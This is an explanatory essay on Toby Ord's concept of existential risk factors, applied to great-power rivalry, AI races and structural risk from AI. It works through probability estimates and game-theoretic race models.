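# Toby Ord's existential risk factors and their use for structural AI risk

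## What is an existential risk factor, and how is its size defined?

An existential risk factor is a condition or event that raises the total chance of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could cause one itself. The usual example is a direct war between great powers, such as the United States and China. Such a war might leave most of humanity alive but still make other disasters more likely, because states at war build weapons faster and stop cooperating. The philosopher Toby Ord gave the idea its present form in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about dangers that could cut off humanity's future. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) used Ord's definitions to ask whether present-day AI could be such a factor.

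### Existential catastrophe and Ord's estimates

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the most obvious case, but humanity could also survive and lose that potential. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, Ord described a ruined planet where the survivors remain foragers forever, and a totalitarian regime that gains global power and never loses it. An existential risk is the risk of any such catastrophe.

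Ord puts the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six. The largest share comes from unaligned AI, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in its review of *The Precipice*, describes as a system that exceeds human intelligence in every respect and has goals at odds with human flourishing. Michael Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, goes through the figures, of which these are the main ones:

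| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, next 100 years | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Unforeseen risks of human origin | 1 in 30 | 3.3 |
| Other risks of human origin | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| All sources together | 1 in 6 | 16.7 |

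The AI figure of 10% is the product of two guesses. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord gave a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. All the estimates allow for the efforts people will probably make as the dangers grow. Ord's numbers for a world that carried on as usual would be substantially higher.

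In the caption to his table of risk estimates, Ord writes that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", which would put the risk from AI between about 3% and 30%. Aird found this margin surprisingly narrow, and thought that uncertainty about whole orders of magnitude might remain appropriate even after a decade of study. Asteroid researchers at least have relevant evidence and tested models. For AI, an estimate of 10% could be a hundred times too high but at most ten times too low. A reader replied to Aird that the margin may reflect rounding, since rounding to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale changes a number by a factor of about 3.2 at most. That explanation fits entries such as 1 in 1,000 better than 1 in 30 or 1 in 50, and a number's coarseness doesn't show how well anyone knows it. Aird's doubt about the margin seems right, at least for AI.

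*A critique of The Precipice* points out that nobody has shown forecasting to be useful more than about five years ahead, and its four authors could not agree on whether unreliable numbers are better than none. For AI in particular, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reported that there was still no standard way to calculate the risk, only each forecaster's subjective judgement. Ord gives numbers anyway because a vague claim cannot be corrected. The estimates are most useful when treated as a stated position that others can argue with.

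Aird also noted that it is unclear which AI risks Ord's one in ten estimate covers. This problem matters more for AI than the width of the margin. Ord's chapter focuses on a system that seizes control, but AI could also cause harm by obeying a malicious owner, or by upsetting the nuclear balance as a side effect of working as intended. If the estimate leaves those risks out, total risk from AI is higher than one in ten, and so is the amount of risk that a factor such as an arms race could affect.

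### Risk factors and security factors

The estimates above divide total risk into what Ord calls silos, one for each cause of catastrophe. Risk factors cut across these silos. To find them, Ord suggests looking for "stressors for humanity or for our ability to make good decisions". *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of critical reading notes, quotes this passage along with Ord's examples: global economic stagnation, environmental collapse and a breakdown of the international order. Ord also gave Fitch the example of mass unemployment caused by AI, which might lead to extreme politics and leave governments less able to deal with other problems.

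The opposite of a risk factor is an existential security factor, a condition that lowers total existential risk. Ord's examples include peace between great powers and strong institutions for avoiding existential risk. Education and prosperity may also be security factors. *Existential risk factor*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, lists concepts similar to Ord's in work on human extinction and on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a vast scale.

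Some conditions fit neither label because they raise risk over part of their range and lower it over another part. Ord treats these as a more complex kind of factor. For example, more economic growth might protect a poor world, which has little to spend on safety, but endanger a rich one, which would reach dangerous technologies sooner.

The same thing can also be both a risk and a risk factor. A pandemic could destroy civilisation, or weaken it enough for a later war to destroy it. Climate change is another example. The forum post *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* concludes from such examples that the distinction has little meaning, and supports this with probability theory. If a factor Y makes a catastrophe X more likely, then observing X also makes it more likely that Y was present. These two statements are mathematically equivalent, so probabilities alone cannot show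 which is the factor.

The point about probabilities is correct but less damaging than the post suggests. As a reply to the post notes, the difficulty is in defining causation and has little to do with existential risk. The equation "force equals mass times acceleration" doesn't specify what causes what either, yet pushing a sofa makes it move. The examples do show that "risk" and "factor" name routes to catastrophe rather than two kinds of thing. A pandemic can lead to catastrophe directly or indirectly, and an analyst who wants its full importance has to count both routes without counting either twice.

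### The model from global health

Ord worked on global health before turning to existential risk, and took the idea of cross-cutting causes from that field. Health researchers divide the world's ill health by disease, but they also ask how much of it would disappear if nobody smoked. Murray and Lopez (1997), in *Global mortality, disability, and the contribution of risk factors*, compared the burden of 107 disorders with the burden attributable to ten risk factors. They could compare the two because they measured both in disability-adjusted life years, which combine years lost to early death with the burden of living with a disability. If someone who died of lung cancer would have lived without smoking, the death counts towards lung cancer in the list of disorders and towards tobacco in the list of risk factors.

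Measuring how much a risk factor contributes requires a baseline to compare it with. For smoking, the obvious baseline is no smoking. A diet with too little fruit and vegetables has no natural zero, so health researchers have used the intake of a population that eats a lot of them, such as Greece's. Existential risk factors require the same choice. "No great-power war" is a clear minimum, but "no international tension" (no rivalry, no fear of war) may describe a world that nobody knows how to imagine in detail. An estimate of what tension contributes therefore means little unless its author says which calmer world it assumes.

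Ord adopted epidemiology's way of asking about risk, but there is no comparable data for existential catastrophes. Epidemiologists can follow large numbers of smokers and non-smokers and count the deaths, whereas nobody has a sample of centuries, some with great-power wars and some without, in which to count existential catastrophes.

### The measure

Applied to existential risk, the question is how much lower total risk over the coming century would be if the factor were at its minimum. With X for an existential catastrophe from any cause and F for the factor, that becomes a difference between two probabilities:

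**contribution of F = Pr(X | F at its present level) − Pr(X | F at its minimum)**

The vertical bar means "given". The first term is total existential risk as things stand. For great-power war, the "present level" is the present chance of a war, since none is under way. The result is in percentage points, the same unit as the estimates for AI or asteroids, and Ord regards this as one of the main attractions of the idea. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that people who worry about existential risk tend to admire someone who works on asteroids but see someone who works on relations between China and America as doing something else. A common unit lets them check whether that instinct is sound.

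Many frightening combinations of disasters contribute little to existential risk because they are so unlikely. If two independent disasters each have a 1 in 100 chance, the chance of both is only 1 in 10,000. To be large, a risk factor has to be fairly likely and act on a risk that is already large. On Ord's figures, if a condition has a 1 in 20 chance of arising and would multiply the risk from natural pandemics by ten, it adds less than 0.01 percentage points to total existential risk. If removing a condition would cut the risks from AI and engineered pandemics by a tenth each, that condition contributes about 1.3 percentage points.

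Few policies can reduce a factor to its minimum, so in practice it also matters how much total risk falls for a small improvement from the present level. This quantity is the factor's slope, and it can differ greatly from the factor's contribution. Imagine an AI race among five companies in which all the danger comes from having at least one rival. Ending the race would remove a lot of risk, but persuading one company to drop out would remove none, because the other four would still be racing. The factor has a large contribution but a slope of zero at its present level.

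### Why the comparison must be causal

Comparing tense periods with calm ones can give a badly wrong estimate of how much international tension contributes to risk, because whatever made a period tense may also have made it dangerous. Suppose there is an even chance that a destabilising new weapon appears. With the weapon, the risk of catastrophe is 20% and the chance of high tension is 90%. Without it, the risk is 5% and the chance of high tension is 10%. Suppose also that tension itself does no harm. Most tense periods are then periods with the weapon, so the average risk is 18.5% in tense periods and 6.5% in calm ones. The difference is 12 percentage points, but tension's true contribution is zero, because reducing tension would not remove the weapon.

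So the second term in the formula has to describe a world in which someone lowers the factor and everything else changes only as a result, rather than the worlds in which the factor happens to be low. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built a theory of causation around this distinction between manipulating a variable and observing it, which is why the reply about the sofa cites him.

In a 2024 update to the book, Ord similarly distinguishes causal from evidential changes in risk, using climate change as an example. Action on climate change has lowered emissions, which lowered the risk itself, so that change is causal. Scientists have also found evidence that the temperature will respond less sharply to emissions than they had feared. That change is evidential, because it lowered the estimate of a danger that had been smaller all along.

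Ord's wording has not always separated a factor's effect on risk from what the factor is evidence of. In the book, he asks readers to consider how much risk would disappear "if you knew that the great powers would not go to war". Knowing that would also suggest that leaders are cautious and that diplomacy works, so a reader might lower their estimate of AI risk even if war had no effect on it. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord instead imagined pressing a button that guarantees there will be no great-power war. The button is the better version because pressing it gives no evidence about how wise anyone already was.

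### Great-power war, worked through

Ord guesses that pressing the button would remove about a tenth of total existential risk over the century. He puts that total at one in six, or 16.7%, so it would fall by about 1.7 percentage points, to 15%.

Working out how dangerous a war would be from its contribution also requires knowing how likely war is. Suppose the chance of a great-power war this century is one in three, and that only war itself adds to the risk. If the risk without a war is 15%, the risk with a war has to be 20%, because two thirds of 15% plus one third of 20% gives the total of 16.7%. If the chance of war is only one in ten, the same contribution requires a risk of almost 32% once war breaks out. People who accept Ord's estimate of a tenth can therefore still disagree widely about how much a war would raise the risk.

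Ord also does not assume that only war itself matters. The button removes the threat of war as well as the war, and the benefits that Ord listed for Wiblin and colleagues, more international cooperation and less building of weapons, would begin long before any fighting was due. In the Cold War, for example, the two superpowers never fought each other directly, but Ord told Fitch that friction between the great powers drove the nuclear build-up. If fear of war adds one percentage point of risk whether or not war comes, a peaceful but fearful century carries a risk of 16%. With the chance of war at one in three, the risk in a century with a war is then 18%. The total contribution is still 1.7 points, but one point now comes from fear and only 0.7 from fighting.

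Even 1.7 points is large compared with most of the risks in Ord's table, and about seventeen times the figure for nuclear war. If both numbers are roughly right, most of what great-power war contributes must come through the larger risks, chiefly AI and engineered pandemics, rather than from nuclear weapons destroying humanity's potential directly. Ord did not set out that calculation, and the tenth is a judgement about the total, not a sum over separate routes (later estimates do try to add up the routes). The total is also uncertain. If one in six is too high or too low by a factor of three, the contribution could be anything from 0.6 to 5 points, even if the tenth is right.

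### Why contributions need not add up

Adding the sizes of several risk factors will usually give the wrong total. The error is smaller for separate risks. The entries in Ord's table sum to about 19%, compared with his stated total of 16.7%, and some of the gap arises because more than one catastrophe could be on its way in the same century. Factors overlap far more, since a single catastrophe may need several conditions at once.

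The contributions of different risk factors can add up to more than the total risk, because one scenario can depend on several factors. If total existential risk is 10%, for example, 8 percentage points of it might come from scenarios that require both an AI race and weak governance. In those scenarios, companies cut corners because they are racing, and no regulator stops them. The other 2 points depend on neither factor. Ending the race would cut total risk to 2%, so the race contributes 8 points. Strengthening governance would have the same effect, so weak governance also contributes 8 points. The two contributions add up to 16 points, even though doing both would cut the risk by only 8.

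Both figures are correct because each gives the effect of removing one factor while the other stays as it is. Once someone has removed one factor, removing the other does not reduce the risk further. Ord made the same point to Wiblin and colleagues with an example of buttons, each of which has its stated effect only if nobody has pressed another one first.

Overlap can also hide risk. If either condition in the example were enough alone to produce the 8 points, ending the race would not reduce the risk, because weak governance would still produce it. Strengthening governance alone would fail for the same reason. Each factor would have a contribution of zero, even though removing both would cut total risk by 8 points, so anyone who looked only at individual contributions would conclude that neither factor was worth addressing.

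## How much do great-power rivalry and AI races add to existential risk?

Ord's estimate that great-power war accounts for a tenth of total existential risk is a single overall judgement. In 2022 the researcher Stephen Clare instead listed the routes by which conflict among the United States, China, India and Russia could lead to an existential catastrophe before 2100, guessed the probability of each step, and arrived at a total of 1% to 2%.

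### Clare's model

Clare sorted the ways great-power rivalry could add to existential risk into three groups. International tension could do harm without any fighting, by discouraging cooperation and speeding up the development of new weapons. A war could destroy humanity's potential directly. Or humanity could survive a war and then succumb to its aftermath.

Most of the ways that war and its aftermath could lead to existential catastrophe are very unlikely. For a victor to impose its values forever, a totalitarian state would have to take over the world after the war and then rule permanently. Clare gives each step a 1% chance, which makes the chance of both 1 in 10,000 even if a war happens. Clare gives a similar figure for a second disaster destroying a civilisation weakened by war. Nuclear war adds little risk, because even a large exchange would have only about a 5% chance of causing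 a severe nuclear winter, and many people might survive one.

More than 99% of the total comes from military technology that doesn't exist yet. Clare estimated three steps for this route, once for a century without a great-power war and once for a century with one:

| Step | Without a war | With a war |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents a transformative new weapon | over 50% | over 50% |
| A state deploys it, deliberately or by accident | 5–30% | 30–70% |
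| Deployment causes an existential catastrophe | 0.1–15% | 0.5–25% |

Few leaders would knowingly use a weapon that endangers everyone, including their own people. But a state that is losing a war may risk using a weapon it has barely tested, which is why war raises the risk in the second row so much.

Clare noted that the total of 1% to 2% lines up well with Ord's tenth, which is about 1.7 percentage points. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because Clare's sum includes the column without a war, and that risk is not part of war's contribution. With the midpoint of each range, a 60% chance that the weapon is invented, and Clare's 35% chance of war, the risk is 0.8% without a war and 3.8% with one, or 1.9% overall. Ruling out war would still leave the 0.8%, more than two fifths of the total. War therefore contributes only about 1.1 points, although Clare sometimes calls the whole 1% to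 2% the risk "due to" war.

Clare's model also errs in the other direction by leaving out international tension, which Clare was too unsure about to quantify. Some of the 0.8% may come from weapons that states would never have built without a rival to fear, and tension could also undermine cooperation on pandemics or AI. Ord's estimate of a tenth includes those effects. Clare's figure is therefore too high for the fighting alone but leaves out some of the risk from rivalry as a whole, and the two errors may not cancel.

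The agreement with Ord's estimate is also not clearly independent. Clare built an earlier version of the model for the *Great power conflict report* by Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropic donors. That version did include a breakdown in cooperation, and most of its risk came from that or from emerging technologies such as advanced AI. Clare calibrated it against the few existing estimates of long-term risk from great-power conflict. If Ord's was one of them, and the later model kept that calibration, the two estimates agree partly because the model was calibrated to match his.

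### The chance of war and the chance that war ends everything

Clare also wrote *Great power conflict*, a career-advice profile for 80,000 Hours that puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three. Such a war needs only 1,000 battle deaths in a year, with at least one of Clare's four great powers on each side, a threshold low enough that a bad border war between China and India would qualify. When Clare checked in March 2023, the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of a third world war with more than 10 million deaths by 2050 at 20%.

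History supports a wide range of estimates for the chance of another great-power war. There were about two such wars per century over the past five centuries, and if that rate still holds, the chance of another by 2100 is about 80%. At the same rate, there was only a 20% chance of going the roughly 80 years since the Second World War without one. This is some evidence that nuclear weapons, trade or something else has made such wars rarer, but luck could also plausibly explain it.

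The profile estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance that a war directly ruins the long-term future this century. The low end starts from five causes (conventional war, nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI and other future weapons), each with about a 0.005% chance of causing extinction. The high end starts from political scientist Bear Braumoeller's statistics on past wars, which imply that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone. At that rate, fifty wars in a century would carry a 1.5% risk, but Clare thinks this is too high and lowers it to 1%. Clare then doubles both ends to allow for wars that leave survivors but set history on a worse course.

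The top of this range is forty times the bottom, and even the top leaves out much of what Ord had in mind. 80,000 Hours notes that the range covers only catastrophes that war causes directly. It excludes, for example, a dangerous AI system that someone releases by mistake because war had wrecked international coordination. A reader can therefore think war itself has a 0.05% chance of ruining the future and still accept Ord's 1.7 points, if they think most of that risk comes from lost cooperation and hurried technology.

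### An objection from the record of past wars

Braumoeller's estimate depends on extending a power law far beyond the data. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in deaths makes a war rarer by a constant factor, however large the war. The Second World War killed about 3% of humanity, which is far short of extinction.

Vasco Grilo's *Can a war cause human extinction? Once again, not on priors* estimates the annual chance of extinction through war at about 6 in 100 trillion. Clare's earlier work had implied about 1 in 8,000. Grilo fitted 111 types of curve, instead of one, to the deadliest tenth of years since 1816 and took the median result of the hundred best fits.

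The choice of data explains almost none of this gap, since Grilo's own power law gave nearly the same answer as Clare's. The method of combining the conflicting curves matters much more. Taking the mean of the hundred results, rather than the median, raises the annual risk to 0.132%, which is ten times Clare's figure and about 20 billion times Grilo's. The mean is this high because of a few curves that predict enormous wars, which barely affect the median. Ryan Greenblatt argued in the comments that those few curves should dominate the estimate if the data can't determine which curve is right. Grilo replied that the mean discards the information in the low estimates.

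Clare conceded that the original estimate was too high, perhaps by a factor of ten, but thought that Grilo's correction went too far. A third of the wars in the dataset were fought before 1900, and they are weak evidence about states with nuclear arsenals and bioweapons research. Clare's position seems fair, since a number that changes by a factor of 20 billion with the method of averaging shouldn't carry much weight in either direction.

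Most of the case for rivalry as a risk factor also survives Grilo's objection, which is about people killed in wars. Grilo would count human extinction by AI as AI risk, not war risk, which is sensible when listing separate causes. But a risk factor matters because of how it affects the risks from other causes. Counts of war deaths can't show whether rivalry makes AI developers less careful, stops states from cooperating against a pandemic, or helps a permanent tyranny gain power. They also don't directly refute Clare's 1% to 2%, because that total is based on guesses about future weapons, not on a power law, though anyone persuaded by Grilo may well find those guesses high.

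### How a race lowers safety

AI is the largest risk in Ord's table, so an AI race is an obvious way for rivalry to add to existential risk even without a war. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave the standard model of how this could happen.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a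 disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable anyone is, themselves included. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster whenever the team wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the cost is ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the two are equal:

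**s = μ / (e × n)**, or complete safety if this is more than 1.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Teams skimp more on safety when there are more rivals or more enmity, and less when μ is higher, because skill then decides the race and skimping gains them little.

Knowing more about each other's capabilities generally makes matters worse. When all capabilities are public, the leading team only has to worry about the runner-up. A leader with a large lead can afford to be careful, but one with a narrow lead cuts precautions until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. With μ set at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

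| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Full enmity, capabilities public | 67% | 83% |
| Half enmity, capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Half enmity, capabilities public | 42% | 67% |

When each team knows only its own capability, extra competitors can make the outcome safer if capability matters enough. This is because weak teams take the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are in the race. However, Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy can get in the way of building trust, which would reduce enmity.

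The percentages indicate the direction of the effects but are not forecasts. Nobody knows the real value of μ or *e*, and in the model the teams choose once, with no regulator and no chance to react to a warning. In this version, a disaster is also no worse than a rival's victory when enmity is at its maximum, which is an odd assumption if the disaster is human extinction.

### When a state would rather stop

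In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) changed that last assumption. In their model, two states each choose whether to pause or race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses and still gets there first has none. The harm from losing control, *C*, can be any multiple of the value of winning safely.

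For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give two thresholds for *C*. Below about 1.6, both states race. Above about 8.9, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. In between, each does what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust. When one state is well ahead, it may want to pause while the state behind sees a chance to overtake. A smaller prize for winning lowers the thresholds and makes a pause easier.

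*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that rivals race however large the catastrophe would be. In the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, states can come close to doing the same. A state that pauses alone doesn't remove the danger, because its rival will probably win and run the 15% risk anyway. In the evenly matched case, pausing alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%. If a small advantage in speed almost guarantees victory, pausing alone barely lowers the risk, and the size of catastrophe that would make a state do it rises into the hundreds. Fear of catastrophe can therefore support a joint pause much more easily than a lone one.

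### How tension and racing feed each other

Hostility is a given in both models, but a race can also create it. A government that believes its rival is close to a decisive lead in AI has a reason to race and, in the extreme, to attack before the rival gains that lead. The rival sees these preparations and becomes more afraid too. 80,000 Hours cites American export controls on advanced chips as evidence that AI is already causing tension with China.

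*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes several ways a race could make war more likely. Faster military AI leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state might hand nuclear launch decisions to a machine. Inspectors can't count AI capability the way they count missiles and planes, so two states could both expect to win. Taiwan makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and the United States and China already have a dispute over the island that could lead to war.

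They also give reasons to doubt that anyone would launch a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power's data centres over what looks like harmless research. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent. Still, even an unjustified fear can make a government quicker to attack.

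Rivalry might also make the world safer in some respects. Clare pointed out that frightened states invest in defences, which can help against accidents as well as attacks, and that a divided world is less likely to make the same mistake everywhere at once. Covid-19, for example, could have been worse if every country had copied one bad policy. The argument about defences has some force for pandemics, since vaccines and good filters work whatever the source of infection. It is weaker for AI, because defences against a foreign attack do little to keep a state's own AI under control. Some defences are also provocative. A perfect missile shield, for example, would protect its owner by making the other side's nuclear deterrent useless. Clare was unsure which effect is larger, and that uncertainty seems right for tension as a whole.

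Easing tension between the United States and China would slow their AI race, and vice versa, so the contributions of tension and racing to existential risk overlap.

### Are states racing?

American politicians and executives often speak as though a race is under way. A congressional commission proposed a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project in 2024, and in September 2026 President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues nevertheless judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The intentions of Chinese companies are less clear, as the head of Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

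As signs of restraint, Roussel and colleagues cite the 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in 2023, the government safety institutes founded since, and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. These show that more people take the danger seriously, but not that any state has slowed down. There is also some evidence against restraint inside companies. Safety researchers resigned from OpenAI and other laboratories in 2024, saying that product deadlines were taking precedence over safety.

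We could prove that a race exists and still not know how much it adds to existential risk. Roussel and colleagues chose their 15% with surveys of AI researchers in mind, but those surveys covered the danger of AI in general, not how much racing adds to it. Ending the race cuts the risk from 15% to zero in their model only because they assume a pause is perfectly safe. To estimate the effect of racing, we would need at least two forecasts from the same people: the chance of an existential catastrophe as things stand, and the chance if an outside intervention ended the race.

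Ord estimates the existential risk from AI at one in ten. If ending the AI race cut that estimate by about a sixth and changed nothing else, total existential risk would fall by roughly 1.7 percentage points, as much as Ord attributes to great-power war.

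## How do risk factors relate to structural risk from AI?

An AI race can end in disaster even if everyone in it is competent and well-meaning, because a competitor that is careful when the others aren't falls behind. Researchers call this a structural risk, meaning one that comes from how AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, or from how these shape AI. Many structural risks involve existential risk factors, so the two ideas are easy to confuse.

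### Accidents, misuse and structure

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued for a structural view of AI risk in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), most analysts sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. In an accident, an AI system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. Misuse is the unethical use of AI, for example to make a fake video that disrupts politics.

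AI can create structural risk without malfunctioning or being misused. For example, AI could become good enough at analysing sensor data to let one country track another's nuclear submarines and missiles. The second country could no longer be sure of being able to retaliate after an attack, so in a crisis even a defensive government would feel pressure to strike first. The war that followed might not involve AI at all.

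Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk from AI to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving. Stopping one careless person does little if the next one will set off the avalanche anyway.

One event can also have several kinds of cause. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. The car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators at first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

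For this reason, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post co-written by the researcher Jess Whittlestone, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk. On this view, a more useful question is how much a given risk would fall if someone changed the incentives behind it, which is close to what Ord asks about risk factors. Asking what share of AI risk is structural would make little sense.

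### How Dafoe connected the two ideas

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, borrowed Ord's term "existential risk factors" to describe indirect effects of AI. People who worry about existential risk tend to concentrate on superintelligence, which offers the most concrete way for humans to lose all power. Dafoe suggested also thinking of AI as a general-purpose technology, like steam power or electricity. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change, and it is hard to blame any one person for these. Work on such indirect causes can be very valuable, just as policies that reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investment in chemotherapy.

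Dafoe's examples include nuclear instability, wars caused by shifts in power, extreme inequality, a decline in public debate, and competition that forces states and companies to sacrifice values that slow them down. The essay presents these as pathways to existential risk or as risk factors, without sorting them into the two groups. Some could be both. AI might help a totalitarian regime take over the world permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe, or it might result in a less competent government that handles other dangers badly.

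"Structural" describes how a harm arises, while "risk factor" describes how a condition affects total existential risk. An AI race is both structural and a risk factor. Monopolies and the loss of privacy are structural harms that AI could cause, but they might barely change the chance of an existential catastrophe. An asteroid strike that humanity survived could be a risk factor because it would weaken civilisation, but its cause would not be structural.

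### Social conditions that make AI more dangerous

Regulators and courts can require every company in a country to keep its emergency brakes enabled, but no authority can impose such rules on states. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the former American defence official Robert Work, who thought the United States would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage from their speed. If every government reasons this way, each will hold back only as long as it trusts the others to do the same.

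Conditions other than competition also matter. Dafoe worried that social media had made democracies more polarised and so less able to shape advanced AI competently. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, which can spread models that other people misuse.

Conditions like these affect the largest risk in Ord's table, so even a small relative increase matters. If a condition raised the risk from AI from 10% to 10.2%, it would add 0.2 percentage points to total existential risk, which is twice Ord's estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war.

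### AI that makes other catastrophes more likely

AI can also increase risks unrelated to losing control of it. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe several ways this can happen, without assuming that AI ever matches human intelligence.

One way AI could increase existential risk is through its effect on power relations between states. American officials fear that China will overtake the United States in AI, and this fear can create a sense of an arms race even if a Chinese lead would not itself be dangerous. The race discourages cooperation and, if it becomes military, makes a nuclear first strike more likely, especially if AI also gives one side better access to the other's secrets. A nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, with widespread famine and possibly human extinction.

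AI can also increase risk by changing what information people see. Social media companies use it to show people whatever keeps them engaged, which is often content that makes them angry. This spreads false claims and lowers trust in government. In a pandemic, fewer people then accept quarantine, masks or vaccines, so the disease spreads further. Covid-19 showed that misinformation can hamper the response to a pandemic, but it is much weaker evidence about a disease that could destroy civilisation, because one that deadly might frighten people into cooperating.

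Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper is conceptual and gives no probabilities. They suggested that relations between states might deserve the most attention, because tension affects five of the six sources of existential risk in their diagram, but they called this conclusion highly uncertain. Counting the sources affected can mislead because some are much larger than others. On Ord's figures, doubling the risk from nuclear war would add 0.1 percentage points to total risk, while raising the risk from engineered pandemics by a tenth would add 0.33. They also deliberately said little about AI's benefits. AI's contribution as a risk factor is its net effect, so any help it gives in stopping cyberattacks or developing vaccines has to be subtracted.

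Their examples predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The AI they described mostly ranked posts, recognised faces and produced deepfakes, and the successful disinformation campaigns of the time relied chiefly on cruder fakes. Today anyone can use a chatbot to write propaganda. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes AI assistants that could also keep adjusting their persuasion to each person's reactions.

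There is also newer evidence of rivalry. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cited China's 2017 plan for AI and a later warning from an American commission. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, reports that the current American administration sees leadership in AI as critical to military dominance, and that China is investing vast resources in AI research, partly for military use. These developments strengthen the case for the early steps of both pathways, but the later steps, from rivalry or mistrust to an existential catastrophe, are as uncertain as they were in 2022.

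### Structural change as the catastrophe

People could also lose control of their future without a war, a pandemic or an AI rebellion. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. The paper argues that a less visible but more important reason is that these systems cannot work without people. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Governments need citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse orders.

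AI could end that dependence. Companies that replaced workers and managers with AI would outcompete those that didn't, and states would face similar pressure from their rivals. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, much as some governments with large oil revenues can ignore theirs. Automated police and armies would make protest easier to suppress.

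Using one system to repair another can make matters worse. If the state supports everyone who has lost a job, for example, it gains power over people just as they lose influence over it. This can happen without any AI system planning a takeover, even if each does exactly what its owner asks. People might even grow richer, but if they permanently lost the ability to decide what happens to them, humanity would have lost its long-term potential, which is an existential catastrophe. The early stages of this process are also a risk factor, because a government that no longer answers to its citizens may handle other dangers badly.

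Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimates a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result. They give no probability of their own. Critch's figure is three times Ord's estimate of existential risk from all causes, but it is one person's judgement.

Kasirzadeh describes a scenario set in 2040 in which AI has weakened societies for years through manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, unemployment and lost rights. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who distrust everything they see cannot agree on a response, and regional wars spread. In Ord's terms, the years of decline are a risk factor for the catastrophe that follows the cyberattack.

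Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can become global, as the Covid-19 outbreak did. This makes a worldwide collapse more plausible, but the collapse would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never rebuild, which interconnection alone doesn't show.

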